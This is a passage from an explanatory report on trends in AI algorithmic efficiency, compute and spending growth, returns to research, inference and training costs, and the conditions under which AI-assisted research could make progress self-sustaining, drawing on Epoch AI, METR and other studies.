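The largest model in these experiments had 29 million parameters, and Epoch AI notes that the results are extrapolated across about five orders of magnitude of compute. Researchers have also spent far more effort tuning transformers than LSTMs, so a better-tuned LSTM might narrow the gap. When Gundlach and colleagues made the difference between the two scaling curves 25% larger or smaller, the two changes still accounted for most of the doublings. The exact multipliers are much less certain than the general result that small tweaks contribute little in total.

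### What happens if compute stops growing

Gains that depend on scale undermine the usual way of separating algorithms from compute. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of a developer who trains the same kind of mixture-of-experts transformer every year, with 4.1 times as much compute as the year before. Although the developer invents nothing new, the model's efficiency rises by 63% a year relative to an LSTM, while it stays at 2× that of an ordinary transformer.

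A yearly rise of 63% with 4.1 times the compute means that the gain over an LSTM grows roughly as compute to the power of 0.35. This gives the following rates for slower growth:

| Growth in compute per year | Measured gain over an LSTM | Measured gain over an ordinary transformer |
|---|---|---|
| 4.1× | 63% | 0% |
| 2× | 27% | 0% |
| 1.41× (fixed budget, better chips) | 13% | 0% |
| None | 0% | 0% |

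If chips stopped improving and budgets stopped growing, much of the measured progress in algorithms would stop too. The factors in the identity for effective compute are therefore not independent. A forecaster who multiplies future compute by an efficiency trend measured against LSTMs will overestimate progress, because developers have already switched to transformers.

New methods could also become harder to find. A method whose advantage grows with scale may look useless or even harmful in a small test, so researchers need large tests to recognise it.

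But scale cannot explain all the progress. Epoch AI notes that models improved over the past year without much growth in training compute, and thinks better data is the more plausible cause. Gundlach and colleagues' study also covers progress only up to 2023 and leaves out reasoning models. One estimate it cites is that reasoning improves models as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute would, but makes inference much more expensive.

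### What it costs to find an improvement

The final training run uses less than half of the compute needed to develop a leading model. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that OpenAI used most of its compute in 2024 for experiments rather than for final training runs or serving users. This result comes from Epoch AI's *OpenAI compute spend*, which combines press reports of the company's total spending with estimates of what the final runs of its released models cost. Epoch AI's *R&D vs training compute* reports that final runs were also a small share of research and development spending at two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai. Experiments use chips less efficiently than final runs do, so they account for a smaller share of FLOP than of spending.

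These budgets are growing fast. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 (but GPT-6 probably won't)* puts OpenAI's spending on research and development compute at about $5 billion in 2024 and a projected $9 billion in 2025. GPT-5's final training run used less compute than GPT-4.5's, but its development probably used more in total, including experiments. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, OpenAI has committed to about $50 billion of compute for all purposes in 2026, roughly three times its total compute budget for 2025.

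*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimates the compute used to develop individual innovations, whereas total spending could rise simply because companies are testing more ideas. It lists 36 innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and adds up the compute used in the experiments of the paper that introduced each one. Nine needed almost none, because they do the same mathematics more efficiently and so require no full training run. For the others, compute per innovation rose by 2.53× a year (95% confidence interval 1.86× to 3.38×). Barnett estimates that chips' performance per dollar improves by about 1.3× a year, so the dollar cost of developing an innovation nearly doubled each year.

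The early innovations were cheap. The experiments in the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP in total. One H100 at 40% utilisation could repeat them in 28 hours, for about $300 at Google Cloud's price in February 2025. If Barnett's trend continues, the typical innovation in 2028 will take 10²⁴ FLOP, which would cost about $7.6 million at the same price and utilisation.

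Barnett's figures leave out failed experiments and later tests at larger scale, so the innovations took more compute than he reports. But researchers may have used more compute because they had more, not because their ideas needed it. About half of the 36 innovations would have been possible with no more than eight H100s. Barnett also didn't measure how much each innovation improved efficiency, so his results show that compute per published innovation rose, but not necessarily compute per doubling of efficiency.

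The number of researchers is harder to establish. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) uses headcounts for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, but these include operations and product staff, so the paper has to assume that the share of researchers stayed constant. Estimates of AI research productivity based on such data are therefore less reliable than those Bloom and colleagues made for chips.

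Algorithmic progress has slowed in older fields of computing. *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve* (Sherry and Thompson, 2021) covers more than 100 families of algorithms for standard problems. Researchers discovered 23 new families in the 1970s and improved 34% of existing ones, but both figures fell in later decades. Some algorithms may have reached their theoretical optimum, and the easy improvements to others may have run out.

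### Research effort and the stock of ideas

Economists often describe this kind of progress with an idea-production equation. In Whitfill and Wu's version, the quality of algorithms *A* improves at the rate

**dA/dt = θ × A^φ × F^λ**

*F* is research effort, θ is a constant, and λ is at most 1. When λ is below 1, researchers partly duplicate one another's work, so doubling their number less than doubles progress. The exponent φ describes how past progress affects future progress. Dividing both sides by *A* gives the proportional rate of improvement, θ × F^λ / A^(1−φ). If φ is below 1, this rate falls as *A* rises, so each further doubling takes more effort than the one before.

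A single number, the *returns* to research, combines the two exponents:

**r = λ / (1 − φ)**

Each doubling of cumulative research effort multiplies efficiency by 2^*r*. If cumulative effort doubles every year, *r* is about 1.6 when efficiency triples each year, 3.3 when it grows tenfold, and 0.65 at Patel and Han's rate of 1.57× a year. Uncertainty about past progress therefore makes *r* uncertain too. Epoch AI reports published estimates of *r* both above and below 1, the threshold for self-sustaining growth if AI systems do the research.

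Research can get harder even when *r* is above 1. In chip making, research effort doubled about every ten years and the number of transistors doubled every two, so *r* was about 5 even though research productivity fell 18-fold.

The equation also shows what happens when research budgets stop growing. For the case with *r* = 1.6, we can assume that effort has doubled every year for a long time and then stays at this year's level. When the doubling stops, cumulative effort is about twice this year's.

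| Years at constant effort | Total effort so far (this year = 1) | Efficiency gain in that year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (effort still doubling) | 2 | 3.0× |
| 1 | 3 | 1.9× |
| 2 | 4 | 1.6× |
| 3 | 5 | 1.4× |
| 4 | 6 | 1.3× |

In this example, gains of 3× a year lasted only as long as research effort kept doubling. They ended even though nothing had run out and the company still paid for as much research as in its best year.

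If better performance came mostly from larger training runs, these calculations overestimate *r*, because they attribute gains from compute to research effort. They underestimate *r* if efficiency grew faster than 3× a year. Epoch AI thinks the net effect of the two corrections is unclear.

### Whether compute or researchers set the pace

Research effort itself combines people and compute, and the dispute is over how well one can replace the other. Whitfill and Wu write it as

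**F = (γ K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ) L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))**

*K* is research compute, *L* is labour and γ is the weight on compute. The important number is σ, the elasticity of substitution. If σ is above 1, a company can keep making progress by adding researchers alone, but if it is below 1, a shortage of compute eventually stops progress. The table shows how much research effort grows when compute stays fixed and both inputs start with equal weight.

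| Increase in researchers | σ = 2.58 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10× | 4.6× | 1.8× | 1× |
| 100× | 35× | 2.0× | 1× |

To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu looked at how the four companies responded as compute became cheaper relative to wages. They had 27 observations, one per company per year. Their first estimate of σ was 2.58, which would mean that compute and researchers can easily replace each other.

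The second version assumes that researchers need experiments near the size of the largest models. *K* is then the number of such experiments a company can afford, and each one becomes more expensive as models grow. In this version, the estimate of σ is −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without more experiments.

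The same data therefore support opposite conclusions, and the data are weak. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute in most years, so they assumed that it was always a third of training compute. This assumption keeps the number of near-frontier experiments constant, and they acknowledge that this could make their second estimate badly wrong. The fraction comes from a press report on OpenAI's spending in 2024 and conflicts with Epoch AI's finding that experiments took more compute than final runs. Using the wrong fraction would not affect σ if the true fraction stayed constant, but it would if the true fraction changed over time.

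Other evidence is mixed as well. Barnett's result for eight H100s suggests that skilled researchers can achieve a lot with little compute, and better-designed experiments can sometimes replace larger ones. But Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, has said that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale", and Gundlach and colleagues' results suggest that the most valuable ones can look unimpressive in small tests. Some ideas are also useless until models are large enough, as reasoning training would probably have been on GPT-2.

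*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats compute for experiments and compute for training as separate bottlenecks. Even with unlimited compute for experiments, a company could discover a method whose advantage grows with scale and still lack the chips for a training run large enough to benefit from it. In practice, experiments and training also compete for the same chips.

### A fixed capability gets cheaper while the best gets more expensive

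Running models has become much cheaper. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) compares GPT-3, which cost $60 per million tokens in June 2020, with Gemini 2.0 Flash, a much better model that cost $0.10 in February 2025. That is a 600-fold fall, or nearly fourfold a year. But buyers who always want the best model have not seen prices fall that much. The same dataset includes o1-pro, a reasoning model that cost $150 per million input tokens.

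*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach and colleagues, 2025) separates the two trends by combining benchmark results with archived price lists. The price of a fixed level of performance fell exponentially. After adjusting for cheaper hardware, and using only open models to limit the effect of changing profit margins, the study estimates a gain from algorithms of about 3× a year (quoted in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, 2026). This roughly matches Ho and colleagues' figure for training, although it measures the cost of running models.

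Yet the cost of running a whole benchmark stayed flat or rose, because people moved to larger models and models that reason for longer. Scores on GPQA-Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, rose only about half as fast when inference spending was held fixed.

The price per token can fall while the price per answer rises. If a new model costs a tenth as much per token but uses 20 times as many tokens, each answer costs twice as much. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) estimates the price per task by multiplying each model's token price by the number of output tokens it uses on a fixed set of tasks. None of the resulting estimates shows whether the price per task rose or fell. The study also applies token counts from July and August 2026 to earlier months, which affects 66% of the observations, and its sample includes only 14 of the 87 models that offered the lowest cost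 for their performance during the period. The fall in token prices is well established, but it is unclear whether the price of completing a task has also fallen recently.

Training similarly becomes cheaper for companies matching existing performance but more expensive at the frontier. Suppose a training run costs $100 million today. If algorithms become 3× more efficient each year and chips provide 41% more compute per dollar, another company could reach the same performance for about $5.6 million in two years. Compute for notable models has grown by 4.1× a year. If that continued, a frontier run in two years would cost about $850 million, even with the better chips. Neither figure includes experiments, on which OpenAI spent more than on its final runs in 2024.

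## What slower hardware and software gains would mean for AI capabilities

Most of the growth in training compute has come from larger budgets. According to Epoch AI, the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, while training costs are rising 3.5-fold a year. Dividing 5 by 3.5 shows that developers get about 1.43 times as many FLOP per dollar each year. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that FP16 speed per dollar grew by 41% a year, so better chips can account for nearly all of that gain. Epoch AI's dashboard has no trend for utilisation, but based on these figures, any improvement in it was probably small.

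The factors multiply, so they can be compared in doublings. Fivefold growth is 2.3 doublings a year, and larger budgets account for 1.8, or 78%. The table adds algorithmic efficiency at three of the published rates.

| Algorithmic gain per year | Growth in effective compute | Share from spending | Share from FLOP per dollar | Share from algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.57× | 7.9× | 61% | 17% | 22% |
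| 3× | 15× | 46% | 13% | 41% |
| 10× | 50× | 32% | 9% | 59% |

The middle row roughly matches an older judgement by Epoch AI that algorithms and training compute had contributed comparable amounts to performance. All three rows understate the role of money, since researchers need chips to run the experiments that lead to better algorithms.

### How long a one-time gain lasts

If compute grows by a factor of *g* each year, it grows by *g*^*t* in *t* years. A one-time gain of *F* is therefore worth

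**years = ln F / ln g**

The table applies this to gains that may still be available. The last column uses the long-run growth in FP16 speed per dollar.

| Remaining gain | Factor | Time at 5× a year | Time at 1.41× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilisation from 20% to 40% | 2× | 5 months | 2 years |
| Utilisation from 20% to 100% | 5× | 1 year | 4.7 years |
| FP8 to FP4 training, full doubling | 2× | 5 months | 2 years |
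| FP8 to FP4 training, rough estimate for a GB200 | 1.4× | 2.5 months | 1 year |
| Four-bit to one-bit training without loss | 1.7× | 4 months | 1.5 years |
| H100 to the physical ceiling on energy efficiency | 207× | 3.3 years | 16 years |

At the frontier, even perfect utilisation, which nobody can reach, would replace only one year of compute growth. The same gains would matter more to a university laboratory on a fixed budget. Its compute grows only as fast as chips improve, so doubling it with better kernels saves two years of waiting for faster chips.

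### From more compute to more ability

Scaling laws describe how a model's loss falls as its training compute grows. If the model gave the correct next token a probability of *p*, the loss for that token is −ln *p*, which is 0.69 for a probability of 50% and 0.11 for 90%. Some loss is unavoidable, because nobody can fully predict what a person will write next. The rest shrinks as a power of the compute *C*:

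**avoidable loss = a × C^(−b)**

Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about AI scaling, told the careers non-profit 80,000 Hours that halving the remaining error takes a million times as much compute. That implies *b* is ln 2 / ln 1,000,000, or about 0.05, so ten times the compute removes only 11% of the avoidable loss. If compute grows 5× a year, a million-fold increase takes 8.6 years. If better algorithms multiply effective compute by another 3 each year, it takes 5.1 years.

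A small fall in errors can still make a big difference to what a model can do. Suppose a task has 100 steps and any mistake ruins it. A model that gets 2% of steps wrong finishes the task 13% of the time. With an error rate of 1% it finishes 37% of the time, and with 0.5% it finishes 61% of the time. Halving the error rate roughly doubles the length of the tasks the model can finish half the time.

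If mistakes became rarer only as fast as the loss falls, that length would double about every five years, but it has doubled far faster. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures a model's *time horizon*, the time a human would need for software tasks that the model completes with 50% probability. From 2019 to 2025, the horizon doubled every seven months (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025, *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*).

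Loss is a poor guide to useful ability. Most words are easy to guess, but a few hard ones may decide whether a program works. Loss from the main training run also doesn't measure the improvements developers make afterwards by using reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, and by letting models use tools or reason for longer.

Another approach relates compute directly to test scores. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into one score, using the method of Ho, Denain and colleagues. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Tom Cunningham of METR and colleagues estimate from Epoch AI's data that the ECI rises by about 6.5 points for each unit increase in ln *C*, or about 4.5 points for each doubling of compute.

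### If kernels, number formats or chips stop improving

The next table uses that slope to compare five scenarios over three years. The first assumes that budgets grow 3.5× a year, FLOP per dollar 1.41× and algorithmic efficiency 3×. It also includes a one-time gain of 2.8×, from doubling utilisation (2×) and switching to four-bit training (1.4×). Each later scenario removes some of these gains.

| Scenario | Effective compute after three years | ECI points gained |
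|---|---|---|
| Everything continues | 9,100× | 59 |
| No more gains from kernels or precision | 3,200× | 53 |
| Chips stop improving as well | 1,200× | 46 |
| Chips improve, but training budgets stay flat and kernels and precision bring nothing | 76× | 28 |
| The same, with research effort flat too | 12× | 16 |

Losing the gains from kernel optimisation and numerical precision subtracts about seven points, as does losing three years of chip progress. Keeping budgets flat subtracts about 24. Developers would reach the 3,200-fold level after 3.4 years without better chips, instead of three, but they would need 5.6 years with flat budgets.

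The absolute figures are probably too high, because the second row implies 17.5 ECI points a year and the actual rate has been about 14. The third and fourth rows also depend on algorithms continuing to improve at 3× a year when compute grows more slowly, which Gundlach and colleagues' results on scale make doubtful.

Whitfill and colleagues make the opposite assumption, that algorithmic progress depends entirely on compute for experiments. In their model, the time horizon depends on training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. Efficiency in turn settles into growing at a fixed multiple of the growth rate of experimental compute. If both kinds of compute grow together, the whole relation simplifies to

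**growth rate of the horizon = k × growth rate of compute**

where *k* is a constant and growth rates are logarithmic. Halving the growth rate of compute doubles the time the horizon takes to double, from seven months to fourteen. If research compute splits between budgets and chips in the same way as training compute, a complete halt in chip progress would lengthen the doubling time to nine months. Flat budgets with improving chips would lengthen it to almost three years.

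They then used OpenAI's projections, in which compute keeps growing at close to its old rate until about 2028 and then slows. In this scenario, AI reaches a one-month horizon at 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, it reaches that horizon seven years later than the trend suggests. The delay is longer at 80% because AI reaches that level of reliability later, so more of the progress must happen after compute growth slows.

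Whitfill and colleagues checked their model by comparing different-sized versions of Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. A single slope explained about 91% of the variation in horizons within these families, although the gains seemed to level off for the largest models. They do not consider this decisive, and they inferred many of the horizons from other benchmarks. Their model also leaves out the possibility that AI researchers could speed up progress without more compute.

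### The dated predictions against the record

In 2023 Chau wrote that AI progress was slowing or close to slowing, and advised economists to assume that capabilities would stay relatively close to 2023 levels. That assumption now looks wrong. GPT-4, the best model at the time, had a time horizon of about four minutes. METR's May 2026 update of its time-horizon tracker lists Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, which is at least 240 times as long.

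Progress on the ECI also sped up. Epoch AI finds that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. In September 2026, Epoch AI ranked GPT-6 Astra first with 166 points and Claude Fable 5.1 second with 164.

Dettmers suggested in late 2025 that meaningful improvements might stop after Google's Gemini. They did not stop in 2026, but his deadline for the end of scaling has not passed.

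| Prediction | Record to late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Capabilities stay close to 2023's (Chau) | Wrong |
| Most sources of progress stall by 2033 (Chau) | Open |
| AGI less than 5% likely by 2043 (Chau) | Open |
| GPU performance per dollar peaked around 2018 (Dettmers) | Wrong for NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs |
| Rack-level gains run out in 2026 or 2027 (Dettmers) | Open, with large gains in inference during 2026 |
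| One or two more years of scaling from December 2025 (Dettmers) | Open until the end of 2027 |

Both measures of capability have limits. METR fits a curve to each model's success rate on tasks of different lengths, and the horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. If a model solves nearly all the tasks, that length lies beyond most of the data and depends on the assumed shape of the curve. METR calls horizons above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. The standard method also gives every model's curve the same slope. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) reanalyses METR's data with other statistical models and questions when horizons are a useful measure of capability.

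Ord raises a different problem in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*, an online discussion of his essays. Reinforcement learning works mainly where a program can check the answer, and companies train hardest on the skills they care about. Benchmarks tend to cover the same skills, so he thinks scores now overstate progress on other skills more than they did before reasoning models. Horizons have risen 240-fold, so even a large bias of this kind would hardly make Chau's prediction right. The bias matters more for judging whether progress is speeding up or slowing down.

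### What rising spending can hide

Models can keep getting better even if each improvement costs more, because developers can offset slower efficiency gains by spending more. Suppose algorithmic gains fell from 3× to 2× a year. Effective compute would still grow at the same rate if training budgets grew 5.25× a year instead of 3.5×. Nobody looking only at benchmark scores would notice the change, but after two years the training budget would be 28 times its starting level instead of 12.

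The ECI cannot distinguish these cases. At 6.5 points per unit of ln *C*, a rise of 14 points takes 8.6 times as much effective compute. If training compute grew fivefold that year, algorithms improved by only 1.7×. If it did not grow at all, they improved by 8.6×. (Extra computation during inference could explain part of the rise in either case.)

The cost of running agents matters for the same reason. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, Ord asks whether costs are rising along with METR's time horizons. A commenter in the discussion thread explained that if human wages are constant, a task that takes a person twice as long is worth twice as much, so a model that can do it is no better value if it costs more than twice as much to run. The commenter doubted that value is this simple, and asked for evidence on how it changes with a model's capabilities. OpenAI argues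 that better models bring in more revenue, which pays for more compute.

Researchers have to hold cost fixed to detect falling efficiency, as Gundlach and colleagues did for inference. Outsiders cannot do the same for training because companies have published little about the compute behind models released since 2024.

### How far money and power can stretch

At 3.5× growth a year, the cost of a training run would rise from $1 billion to $100 billion in 3.7 years, and to about the annual output of the United States in a little over eight. Growth has to slow before then, and it would slow much sooner if Nesov's guess of about $100 billion for a single training system is right.

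Chip supply is already growing more slowly than training compute. The total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 but has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. If that rate holds and the compute used by the largest training run grows fivefold a year, the run's share of new chips will double every year. If its share were 1% today, it would need all of them in under seven years.

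Electricity is harder to buy quickly. The largest data centres are approaching one gigawatt, roughly the consumption of a million American homes, and one of that size takes about two years to build. If speed per watt improves by 55% a year, the rate reported by Del Sozzo and colleagues, then increasing compute fivefold each year requires 3.2 times as much power each year. If a training run used a full gigawatt today, its counterpart in three years would need about 34 gigawatts, unless it ran for longer.

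Known construction plans fall well short of that rate. The largest known AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100s. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion to reach 3.7 million by January 2028, a little more than doubling each year. Developers can make up some of the difference by training for longer or linking several sites. Epoch AI thinks the trends in compute, cost and power can continue through 2030.

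Local opposition may also slow data-centre construction. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites figures from *The Economist* showing that American developers cancelled at least 20 projects because of local opposition in the first three months of 2026.

### Why Ord expects slowing from 2027

Ord's forecast depends more on the end of some unusually cheap growth than on hard limits. In February 2026 he wrote in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* that the compute used for reinforcement learning could still grow about tenfold before it matched that of pretraining, the main stage of training on text. He thought companies could afford another tenfold increase after that.

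The two increases require very different amounts of additional compute. Suppose pretraining takes 100 units of compute and reinforcement learning takes 10. The first tenfold increase in reinforcement learning raises the total from 110 to 200, less than double. The second raises it from 200 to 1,100. Once reinforcement learning dominates the total, scaling it further increases the total almost proportionally.

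He therefore predicted "appreciable slowing in 2027+ rather than 2026", though he expected new data centres and better engineering to make the slowdown harder to see. He also thought METR's time horizons might keep rising because companies were spending more on inference. Strong results in 2026 are consistent with this forecast, so they are only weak evidence for or against it. He roughly estimates that scaling will matter about half as much as it did, but accepts that a new method of scaling could restart progress.

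*Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, argues that growth would remain immense even if AI investment stabilised as a share of the economy. It puts growth at ten times every 1.6 years, or 4.2× a year. That is the product of the two rates in the flat-budget scenario, 1.41× from chips and 3× from algorithms. The argument is persuasive only if algorithms can keep improving that fast without growth in research budgets. If research effort also stays flat, the gain over three years is 12-fold instead of 76-fold.

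### Whether AI can do the extra research

AI systems could supply the missing research effort themselves. Cunningham and colleagues calculate how useful they would have to be for progress to accelerate without any growth in compute or human labour. The condition multiplies three numbers:

**r × (extra research effort per ECI point) × (ECI points per unit of ln efficiency) > 1**

Here *r* is the return to research. Cunningham and colleagues set it to 1 because they estimate that research effort and algorithmic efficiency have both roughly tripled each year. The last number is 6.5, assuming that better algorithms raise the ECI as much as more compute does. Each ECI point then has to raise research productivity by 1/6.5, or about 15%.

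A 1% improvement in algorithms raises the ECI by 0.065 points. Each point increases research effort by 15%, so effort rises by about 1%. That extra effort improves algorithms by another 1%, so each gain leads to another of the same size.

Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate that each point actually raises productivity by 9%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. Anthropic's staff have since reported that Claude makes them about four times as productive, which works out to about 9% per point, compounded over the 16 points. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, but they also think the effect per point has been growing.

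A loop below the threshold can still offset part of a slowdown. At 9%, each round of improvement leads to another about 56% as large. In the long run, this multiplies the effect of any other growth in research effort by 1/(1 − 0.56), or about 2.3. If the true productivity gain were twofold instead of fourfold, the multiplier would be only 1.4.

The threshold is uncertain because *r* depends on the rate of algorithmic progress, one of the least certain numbers in the field. With research effort still tripling each year, Epoch AI's best guess of 10× a year gives an *r* of 2.1 and lowers the threshold to 7%, below the estimated 9%. Patel and Han's 1.57× a year raises it to 37%. The conclusion that AI progress is not yet self-sustaining therefore depends on which estimate is right.

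Automation could also speed up progress only briefly. Suppose training costs come equally from two processes, and AI makes one 50 times as efficient but cannot improve the other. Total cost falls from 2 units to 1.02, a gain of just under 2×, and then progress stalls. Kernel optimisation could follow this pattern, because AI agents are good at it but the possible gains are limited. Better data for reinforcement learning may leave more room for improvement, because AI systems could help design new training tasks.

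AI companies are using AI for more of their research and engineering. Anthropic reported that its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. It also compared research decisions made by people and by Claude. Claude Mythos Preview made the better choice 64% of the time, up from 50% for models released in 2025. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. In October, Epoch AI found that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at public prices, was doubling roughly every month.

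Most of these figures measure effort or activity, not how much models have improved. Agent use that doubles monthly could mean that agents are extremely valuable, or that each further improvement requires far more of them. If capabilities were consistently improving twice as fast, the ECI frontier would rise by about 28 points a year, but Epoch AI still describes the rise since September 2024 as linear, at 14 points a year. However, the surge in agent use is recent, and models released in autumn 2026 came partly from research done before it.
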